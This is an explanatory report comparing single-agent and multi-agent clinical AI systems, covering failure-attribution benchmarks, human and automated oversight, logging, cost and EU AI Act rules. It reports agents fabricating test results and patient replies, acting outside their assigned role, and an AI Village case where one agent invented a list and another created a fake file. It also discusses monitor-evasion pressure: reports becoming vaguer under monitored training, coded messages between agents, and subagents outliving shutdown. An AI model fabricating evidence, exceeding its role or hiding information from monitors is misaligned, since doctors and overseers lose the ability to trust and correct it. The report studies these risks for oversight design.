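The error paths matter most. Removing them cut step accuracy on the hand-designed teams from 32.8% to 1.7%, while removing the loops cut it only to 31.0%. The method narrowly beat the previous best, finding the step in 19 of those 58 runs, compared with 17.

The last stage relies on a model's prediction of what would have happened, because the method never reruns the system. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that only a rerun can establish the cause.

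This approach would probably have trouble with the missing drug name, because the graph follows information from one step to the next and the note specialist never passed on the word "amiodarone". Liao and colleagues also check for required actions that an agent skipped. That would help if the note specialist had been told to list every drug, but not if nobody had thought to require it.

Even imperfect attribution can be useful. *AgenTracer* trained a small model to find decisive errors and gave its feedback to existing multi-agent systems, whose performance improved by 4.8% to 14.2%.

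### Planted errors and single agents

In July 2026, *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) made the task much larger and its labels more certain. Its pipeline replays a successful run exactly up to some point, then plants an error that makes the run fail, so the researchers know which step was decisive. The benchmark has 12,326 failed runs from 26 existing benchmarks, covers three modalities and, unlike the first version, includes many single-agent runs.

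Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoEvo-RSI*, tested several recent models on the multi-agent runs and on the earlier benchmarks. The results for one of them, Qwen3.8-Max, show how much the score depends on the kind of failure:

| Benchmark | Kind of failure | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-designed teams | Natural, outputs only | 50.0% | 12.1% |
| Who&When, automatic teams | Natural, outputs only | 64.3% | 11.1% |
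| TraceElephant | Natural, full record | 47.0% | 32.4% |
| Who&When Pro, multi-agent runs | Planted | 65.0% | 72.4% |

The model found planted errors about six times as often as natural ones in Who&When. Planted errors may stand out more from the steps around them. They can also leave other clues. *BLADE* (2026), another attribution method, had to remove data from the files that revealed where the error was. In the last row, the model identified the right step more often than the right agent, although anyone who finds the step should also be able to name the agent if only one agent acts at each step. Some of its wrong answers about agents may therefore come from how the agents are labeled.

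Su and colleagues left out the single-agent runs because models already attributed those failures almost perfectly. This is the most direct comparison of the two designs, and it goes against the claim that separate agents make errors easier to find. Naming the agent is trivial when there is only one, but a model still has to find the step where the error occurred. The comparison isn't matched, because the single-agent and multi-agent runs come from different systems. Planted errors may also be especially easy to spot in a single agent's record.

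With natural failures, the difference nearly disappears. TraceElephant includes 44 failed runs by SWE-Agent, a single agent that fixes software. The method that read complete traces found the faulty step in 29.6% of them, compared with 30.6% and 30.8% for the two multi-agent systems. The tasks also differed here, since the multi-agent systems answered general questions. Neither benchmark shows a clear advantage for specialists. Su and colleagues didn't test the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which may well be better at finding errors in both designs.

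### The best parts, a worse system

Anyone looking for the agent that made an error assumes that some agent is at fault. The review *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 1,600 multi-agent traces in which poor coordination and poor system design did as much harm as individual models' errors. An engineer might hope to avoid such failures by testing each agent separately and choosing the best one for each job.

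Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, tried this with records of real patients who had come to an emergency department with abdominal pain. They divided diagnosis into three jobs: ordering examinations and tests, classifying laboratory values as high, normal or low, and ranking the possible diagnoses. They scored eight models on each job in 1,190 cases, then built a system from the three winners. On another 1,190 cases, it did much worse than the leading alternatives:

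| System | Orders tests | Classifies laboratory values | Diagnoses | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best individual parts | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.7% |
| Most accurate multi-agent system | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | 77.4% |
| Most accurate single agent | One model does everything | Same model | Same model | 75.6% |

The researchers picked the two leaders from 26 multi-agent systems and eight single agents after the test, which makes the leaders look slightly better than they are. But the system of winners was more accurate than only two of the other 25 multi-agent systems and one of the eight single agents.

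Its most striking failure was that the diagnosis agent invented test results in 165 cases, compared with five for the most accurate multi-agent system. The agent also tried to order tests in 165 cases, although that wasn't its job. Bedi and colleagues attribute this to missing information, because GPT-4o sometimes stopped before ordering an essential scan. But they counted only 84 cases of insufficient information, so missing information can't easily explain all the invented results. They also suspect that the diagnosis agent handled reports from unfamiliar models poorly. In the individual tests, Gemini had diagnosed patients from information it gathered itself.

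Part of the paradox comes from how the winners were chosen. The score for ordering tests was the share of recommended kinds of test that an agent covered, divided by the number of tests it ordered. This rewards an agent for ordering fewer tests, even if the diagnosis agent needs one more scan. Across all the systems, the score had no detectable relationship with diagnostic accuracy. A better score for each agent might have predicted the whole system's performance more accurately, but it would have to measure whether the next agent can use the output.

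The study also shows how hard it can be to assign blame. GPT-4o did what its score rewarded when it didn't order the scan, and Gemini made up the missing information. The diagnosis might have been correct if GPT-4o had ordered the scan, or if Gemini had said the scan was missing.

The models are now old and every patient had one of four diseases, so the percentages may not apply to current systems, but the broader comparison is still informative. Multi-agent systems beat single agents in 78% of pairings on ordering tests and 88% on classifying laboratory values, but only 53% on diagnosis. An engineer who checked only the first two tasks would have expected a much larger benefit for diagnosis.

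### Records of repair and harm

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, studied a system in which attribution is almost automatic. A planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor solves the question with the planner's answer in its context, and a critic reviews both and gives the final answer. The software stores every answer in the same format. Once someone supplies the correct answer, a few fixed rules identify where the error began. If the correct answer is B, the record might look like this:

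| Planner | Executor | Critic | What happened | Origin of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | B | B | Executor repaired the answer | None |
| B | B | C | Critic harmed the answer | Critic |
| B | C | C | Executor harmed the answer | Executor |
| C | D | A | Nobody repaired the answer | Planner |

Over hundreds of questions, these records give a *repair rate* and a *harm rate* for each model in each role. Barrak found that models were fairly consistent as planners but varied much more as critics. An engineer can use the rates to find and replace a critic that harms more answers than it repairs, which would be impossible with only the final answers.

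The structured hand-off also improved accuracy in some cases. With Claude Sonnet 4 in all three roles, accuracy on a set of programming questions rose from 61.4% to 97.6%. Formatting probably explains part of this large gain, because the hand-off also checks that each agent passes on a valid answer. On logic questions, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 3.8. Gemini 2.5 Pro working alone scored within about a point of the best structured pipeline on all three question sets.

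These simple rules give the wrong result in the last row of the table. The planner is recorded as the source of the error, even though the executor and the critic each had the question and gave a new wrong answer.

The method is also hard to apply to agents that specialize in images or notes. Barrak's agents all answer the same question, so every stage can be marked against one answer key. An image report isn't a diagnosis, so a radiologist would have to write a reference report for each set of images. Even then, "patchy shadows in both lungs" would get full marks in the run that ended in pneumonia. For joint evidence, the reference would also have to list what the other agents need from each report.

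### One continuous record

A single agent that reads the images, the blood table and the note in one generation leaves a much simpler trace, because the engineer doesn't have to reconstruct which agent received what. If the first error in the text is "these shadows indicate infection", the engineer can find it by reading from the top, although that sentence may not have determined the answer.

The near-perfect attribution in Who&When Pro doesn't necessarily extend to this design. Who&When Pro's single agents work through a series of separate actions, which divide their records into steps. One long generation about a patient may have no such divisions, because the model can describe the shadows, mention the drug and judge the likelihood of infection in the same sentence.

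With a single agent, the engineer can't test one part separately. In a multi-agent system, an image specialist can process 500 stored scans overnight, and a radiologist can then count the shadows it missed. If it misses too many, the engineer can replace it and leave the other agents alone, though Bedi and colleagues' results are a good reason to retest the whole system afterwards. The engineer could give the single agent only the images, but this would show how it reads them without the note, which it had in the run that failed.

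## What the choice means for human and automated oversight

Engineers, doctors, and monitoring programs all oversee the system, and each must be able to notice a problem, understand it, contest the result, and stop or correct the system. An engineer can spend a day investigating a failed run, while a doctor may have ten minutes to decide whether to approve a diagnosis. A monitoring program may have thousands of diagnoses to check, but it can process all the text behind them.

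Suppose the system again tells the amiodarone patient's doctor that pneumonia is most likely. This time the note specialist did report "amiodarone for one year", but the synthesis leaves it out.

### Four tasks for an overseer

If a single agent's answer omits a drug, the doctor can notice only by rereading the patient's note. In a multi-agent system, the doctor can easily open a specialist's report that names the drug, but a confident synthesis gives them no reason to. The reports therefore help busy doctors mainly when software highlights the relevant findings, for example by listing those not cited in the synthesis. An automated monitor can compare every report with the synthesis. It can also compare a single agent's answer with the original note, so specialist reports help it most with images, where it would otherwise have no written description to compare.

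A monitor that is itself a language model may share the system's blind spots. If the image specialist mistakes fluid for infection, a monitor running on the same model may well approve the report. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, cite an evaluation of more than 350 models in which two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. Gradient Institute wrote their framework for the Australian industry department, but it does not commit the government to anything.

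Human reviewers get tired. Reid and colleagues say that reviewers come to over-trust automated output, and that repeated requests for approval turn review into a reflex. They suggest planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. In an invented example, doctors catch 18 of 20 planted errors with half an hour per case, but 9 of 20 during a normal shift. These doctors can find most of the errors when they have enough time, so giving them a longer record to read could make things worse.

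Understanding a problem takes expertise as well as a good record. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of systems that analyse tissue images, cites an experiment in which physicians looked for errors in a model's reasoning. Physicians with more expertise were generally more successful, with a rank correlation of 0.917. An emergency doctor may not be able to judge whether "patchy shadows" is right, however clearly the image specialist writes. But the doctor can send a separate image report to a radiologist along with the images.

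To contest a result, a doctor needs something specific to disagree with. Lu and colleagues recommend letting the reviewer accept, amend, reject or escalate each conclusion. In a multi-agent system, the doctor can correct one specialist agent's report and have the orchestrator rewrite the synthesis, although orchestrators don't always follow corrections. With a single agent, the doctor can add an objection such as "could this be the amiodarone?" and rerun the case. If the answer then changes to drug injury, that is only weak evidence for the objection, because models tend to go along with suggestions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that separate contexts weaken this tendency.

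Stopping a single agent is simple but usually comes too late to matter, since the doctor receives the answer only after the model has finished. A specialist system pauses between steps, so if the chest images fail to upload, a program can halt the run before the orchestrator uses the image report. But stopping several agents is harder. Reid and colleagues warn that the agents an orchestrator has started may keep running after someone shuts the orchestrator down. This wastes some computation if the system only writes diagnoses, but if it can order tests, a leftover agent could send the patient for a scan that the doctor has already cancelled. To prevent this, the orchestrator can pass a shutdown signal to every agent, and each agent can have a time limit in case the signal fails.

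### Thirteen builders and a catch-22

People who build these systems don't agree on what would make one transparent. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (June 2026) interviewed 13 people at one large technology company. Eight had technical jobs, such as software developer or data scientist, and five had other roles, such as product manager or designer. All had built a multi-agent tool or working prototype and used it in their daily work.

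Their answers would require quite different records. The left column below groups the meanings they gave, and the right column applies each to the amiodarone case:

| What transparency meant | What it would require here |
|---|---|
| Knowing the system's limits | A notice that the image specialist can't tell infection from drug injury |
| Debugging | Everything each agent had in its context when it wrote its report |
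| Following the agents' exchanges | A chat view, or a diagram of which report went where |
| Auditing | A chain from the diagnosis back to the data behind it |
| Reproducibility | Open models and code, so that another hospital can rerun the case |
| Trust | A plain summary, and proof that the system works |
| Evaluating the output | A measure of bias or confidence beside the diagnosis |

One participant wanted to know "at every moment, what does this agent know", because a fault could enter at that point. Another thought it was too early to offer ordinary users much transparency and wanted to show developers the inner workings first. Naik and colleagues point out that different users' needs can conflict. The detail a developer wants may overwhelm a doctor, and a summary that suits the doctor may leave out what an auditor needs.

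Specialist agents give a developer or auditor more intermediate steps to examine. They do little to help a user learn what the system can't do, since the manufacturer has to test and document those limits under either design. A single agent's results are probably easier to reproduce, because another hospital would need only one model and one set of instructions to rerun the case.

The catch-22 in the title comes from a participant who considered transparency crucial for long-term trust but doubted that new customers would ask for it. In this participant's view, customers first want to be convinced that the system "actually works" and start to demand transparency once they depend on it. Another participant said that developers usually think about transparency "when things don't go as expected".

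Nobody can create a log after the event. Suppose a hospital tries out a specialist system for six months and stores only the final diagnoses, because the doctors only want to know whether it is accurate. If the first serious error happens in the third month, the assignments and reports that could explain it no longer exist. The hospital needs to store these records from the start, even if it doesn't design a good way to display them until the doctors want one.

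The study collected opinions from only one company, and none came from doctors using such a system. It also made no comparison with a single-agent system, so it shows what people want from a record but not which design better provides it.

### Readable agents, unreadable run

Reid and colleagues describe an oversight failure specific to multi-agent systems. Each agent's log can be complete and easy to read while the whole run is very hard to follow, because planning and reasoning are spread across several contexts and the messages between them.

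In the run where the note specialist reported only "Irregular heartbeat, on treatment", its report was a fair answer to the orchestrator's assignment, "Summarise the cardiac history", and the image report was accurate. A reviewer who reads the three logs one after another may find nothing wrong. To discover the failure, the reviewer has to connect the shadows in one log with the drug name in another, and then check that the name never reached the orchestrator.

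The number of messages to review grows quickly. If an orchestrator sends one assignment to each of three specialists and each reports back, they exchange six messages per round. After three rounds, the default limit in Agent-Omni, a doctor with ten minutes to review all 18 messages would have about half a minute for each.

A longer example in the framework comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of the agents were organising an event. One, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. The other agents found the file and treated it as proof that the list was real. They searched for the list for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

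The search looks reasonable in the log of an agent that found the file later, because a file with the right name was there. A reviewer can discover that the evidence was worthless only by combining that log with the record of who created the file and what it contained. No agent needed to send a false message for the error to spread, so a monitor that read only messages could also have missed it.

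An automated monitor therefore needs two kinds of record. The *joined record* links the agents' actions in order, so the monitor can find failures in how the agents interact. Each agent's own record contains what was in its context, which shows what it could have passed on. With only the messages, a monitor could detect that the orchestrator never received the word "amiodarone", but not that the note specialist had it. If it had only separate logs, it would have the word and the shadows but no link between them, and each log by itself would fit a good run as well as a bad one.

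Joining the logs requires some planning. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running agent its own identifier, since two copies of the same specialist may handle different assignments. They also recommend logging the whole chain of actions, messages and intermediate outputs, and suggest recording what each agent inferred from the messages it received. An engineer could then find out whether the orchestrator took "on treatment" to mean an ordinary heart drug or never considered the question. But a model would write this record of inferences, so it may not be faithful.

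Even with a complete joined record, a monitor may miss a lot. The best method Chen and colleagues tested found the decisive step in only about 30% of failed runs. Reid and colleagues propose testing records more directly by giving human reviewers a sample of finished runs and asking them to reconstruct what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened. The scores would include accuracy, the time taken and the number of messages missed. This would be a good way to compare the two designs, but Reid and colleagues report no results.

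With a single agent, reviewers don't have to combine logs from different agents, but the run isn't necessarily easier to explain, because the model may have connected the evidence without writing the connection down.

### When monitoring changes the messages

Oversight can also make the record less informative. Suppose a developer trains a specialist system and lowers its reward whenever a monitor flags a disagreement between reports. The system can earn more reward by resolving disagreements properly, but also by having the image specialist replace "compatible with infection, fluid or inflammation" with "lung changes noted", which is too vague to contradict the other reports. After enough training, the reports may look more consistent simply because they contain less information.

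Reid and colleagues call this adaptation pressure. They also describe a more extreme form, in which agents come to pass information in codes that a human reader would not recognise. They recommend keeping both the content of the agents' messages and the monitor's scores out of the training reward. A hospital that never trains a model could still create a weaker version of this pressure if its staff kept rewriting the prompts until the monitor raised fewer flags.

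Another precaution is to have a program paraphrase each message before the next agent receives it. This blocks many hidden signals but not all. It is also risky in medicine, where a paraphrase could drop a critical qualifier, so a developer who used it would also have to store the original wording.

The same pressure affects a single agent's reasoning text. Reid and colleagues consider it somewhat fortunate that models reason in readable language at all, a result of training on human writing. They worry that further training for performance will favour shorter and less readable forms. Neither design avoids this pressure, but specialists expose more text to it because their messages help the system complete its task as well as inform the overseer.

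### The price of the extra record

Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, measured what an agent system costs in tokens and delay. They compared the model Llama-4 with OpenManus, an open-source agent system that ran on the same model and could search the web, run code and edit files. They also built medical versions of OpenManus, including one with a tool for analysing images. The table compares Llama-4 alone with the best-scoring version of the agent system on each test:

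| Test | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, agents | Tokens per case, alone | Tokens per case, agents | Seconds, alone | Seconds, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated patient interviews | 51.4% | 60.3% | 14,576 | 168,957 | 32.2 | 68.9 |
| Difficult medical questions | 23.2% | 30.3% | 276 | 29,150 | 0.08 | 20.0 |
| Image cases, images at the start | 25.0% | 27.5% | 25,136 | 206,124 | 28.8 | 88.9 |
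| Image cases, images on request | 30.0% | 29.2% | 17,055 | 209,535 | 28.9 | 71.1 |
| Exam questions with images | 10.3% | 15.5% | 2,129 | 20,022 | 5.1 | 13.4 |

The agents used 8 to 12 times as many tokens on four of the tests and about 106 times as many on the difficult questions. Only the gain on the difficult questions was statistically significant. On the exam questions with images, the difference between 10.3% and 15.5% is three more correct answers out of 58.

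The models date from 2025, so their accuracies are weak evidence about current systems. The agents also divided the work by tool and step, not by modality. The ratios are probably a better guide, since CHORAL and Vivaldi also used at least five times as many tokens as their single-agent versions.

The extra reading time may be a bigger burden than the extra computation. At a hypothetical rate of $2 per million tokens, a simulated interview would cost about 3 cents with the model alone and 34 cents with the agents. But if the agents' longer record added three minutes of reading per case, a doctor with 40 cases a day would spend two more hours reading. Token counts overstate the amount of reading, because they include the same text again each time a model rereads it. Even so, clinicians who tried CHORAL complained about its length.

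Some of what an overseer would read is also false. Liu and colleagues checked the agents' reasoning by hand for replies that the patient never gave and test results that nobody had requested. The version with the highest accuracy in the interviews produced 461 of these inventions in 214 cases. The agent treated 94 of them as fact when it spoke to the patient, and these affected 77 cases. The researchers could count these errors because the system had written them down, which favours keeping a detailed record. But a doctor reading that record would have to separate about two inventions per case from the real findings. Liu and colleagues didn't count inventions for Llama-4 alone, so the numbers don't show that the agents invented more than it did.

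### When several agents are warranted

Lu and colleagues looked for the circumstances in which this price is worth paying. They use "agentic" for a system in which an intermediate finding can change what happens next, and they consider such a design most defensible when a case has three properties:

1. The evidence comes from different kinds of sources, and no single validated model can take all of them.
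2. The next step depends on an intermediate result.
3. The output includes evidence that a person can inspect independently.

For a narrow task with one kind of input and a fixed set of answers, such as detecting cancer cells in a lymph node, a single validated specialist model with no orchestrator is usually preferred. An orchestrator would have nothing to coordinate, and it would add delay and another chance of fabricated output.

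The amiodarone case meets these conditions only in part. Current general models can take images, a blood table and a note together, so whether the first condition holds depends on validation. A hospital might have a thoroughly tested model for chest images but none tested on whole patient files. The second condition holds if the shadows should prompt a question about drugs that injure the lungs, but not if an ordinary program lists every patient's drugs at the start, which would be simpler and more reliable. The third holds for the blood table and the note, and for the images if a radiologist is available.

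A single agent that can call an image model and search a drug database could also satisfy all three conditions, so they are best treated as a minimum for using several agents. Lu and colleagues are also cautious about what inspection achieves, since none of the systems they reviewed had been tested to see whether its written reasons matched the computation behind them or helped pathologists detect errors.

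Companies seem to have reached similar conclusions. Reid and colleagues consulted industry in mid-2026 and found that few organisations had deliberately connected several agents. When a customer service system passed a query to a specialist agent, it typically included the entire original context, and often only one agent was active at a time. Sharing the full context makes it unlikely that one agent will omit what another needs, but it also removes the isolation that makes specialist reports independent.

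### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules on record-keeping (Article 12), transparency (Article 13) and human oversight (Article 14) for "high-risk" systems. None of these rules specifies how many agents a system must have.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to allow for "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system", according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a copy of the article from the law firm Mishcon, lists three purposes the logs must serve: helping to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, supporting monitoring after the system goes on sale, and letting the organisations that use the system monitor its operation.

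Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for those organisations to interpret its output and use it properly, and to come with instructions that cover its abilities and limits. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies, disregard or override an output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much.

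The rules don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (8 July 2026) amended the Act, and according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it rescheduled the whole group of obligations that includes these three articles. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. Only one had appeared by October 2026.

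A diagnostic system that needs outside assessment as a medical device would currently fall under the later date, although Lu and colleagues note that a 2025 proposal from the European Commission could change how the Act treats such devices. On a practical reading of the three articles, the two designs would have to supply:

| Rule | Single agent | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Record-keeping | Inputs, instructions, model version, output and time of each run | The same for every agent, with all assignments and reports joined by run |
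| Transparency | Known limits, accuracy, and how to interpret the answer | The same for the whole system, plus what each report covers and how the orchestrator uses it |
| Human oversight | A way to override the answer and stop the model | A way to override the synthesis, and a stop that reaches every agent |

The specialist system has more to document and more parts that can change. Replacing the image specialist's model or rewriting its prompt can alter the diagnosis, so the manufacturer has to record the change and test the whole system again. The system's reports help with compliance because they give an overseer more places to detect an anomaly, but they don't provide oversight if nobody reads them. The psychiatrist who was reassured by CHORAL's deliberation without reading it showed the over-reliance that Article 14 is meant to prevent.

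*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs fall short of Article 12 when people and AI work together. These logs record inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors, but many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. Although this is one legal argument and not a ruling, acting on it would take little effort. In both single-agent and multi-agent systems, the software could record whether the doctor accepted, amended, rejected or escalated the diagnosis, along with the doctor's name, the time and the evidence, as Lu and colleagues recommend.

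Lu and colleagues also warn that these logs contain patient data and need the same protection as other clinical records. Protecting them takes more work when the system uses specialist agents, since several may copy the same private detail into their reports. The software can avoid some copying by storing a hash of each image and a reference to the hospital's archive. An auditor can then retrieve the original and confirm that it is the file the specialist received.

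### One patient, three readings

Suppose a hospital has both designs available and handles 40 cases like the amiodarone patient's each day.

For a *routine reading*, the doctor has a few minutes and mostly needs a correct answer that is quick to check. A single agent with labelled evidence suits this need. Its answer can cite the medication line in the note, the blood table and the relevant region of the image, all of which the doctor can check without reading messages between agents. An ordinary program can also search the drug list for anything known to injure the lungs and warn the doctor if the answer doesn't mention it. If the agent wrongly diagnoses pneumonia, that warning is more likely to expose the mistake than four reports the doctor doesn't read.

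In a *disputed reading*, the single agent's answer is drug injury, but the doctor thinks the shadows look like infection. Independent evidence is now worth the extra work, so the hospital runs the case through the specialist agents and stores the image description before any agent's output mentions amiodarone. If that description also reports a pattern more typical of infection, the doctor has a concrete reason to doubt the first answer, and a radiologist can examine that one point. The orchestrator's output should list the evidence for each diagnosis, including any evidence it set aside.

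Using specialists selectively keeps the cost down. If a specialist run costs 12 times as much as a single-agent run, near the top of the usual range in the clinical benchmark, sending all 40 cases to specialists costs as much as 480 single-agent runs. Running the single agent on every case and the specialists on only two disputed cases costs as much as 64. But doctors won't dispute errors they don't notice, so the specialists won't review those cases. Also sending the specialists one randomly chosen undisputed case a day brings the total to 76 and gives the hospital some idea of what its doctors are missing.

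However, the specialists' reports explain only the run that produced them. An overseer can't use them to learn why the single agent reached its answer, even if both systems give the same diagnosis.

That limits what they can contribute to a *later audit*. Suppose the single agent diagnosed pneumonia, the doctor accepted it, and a safety board investigates a year later. The auditor needs the record from the day of the diagnosis: the inputs, instructions, model version, answer and doctor's decision. From that record, the auditor can establish that the word "amiodarone" was in the model's context but missing from its answer. To find out whether the images affected the diagnosis, the auditor would have to run the same model again with the images replaced.

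If the hospital had used specialist agents that day and kept the joined record, the auditor could find the step where the drug's name disappeared and decide whether to change the orchestrator's assignment, the note specialist's instructions or the synthesis. The auditor could do this even if the model's provider had since withdrawn it, making a rerun impossible.
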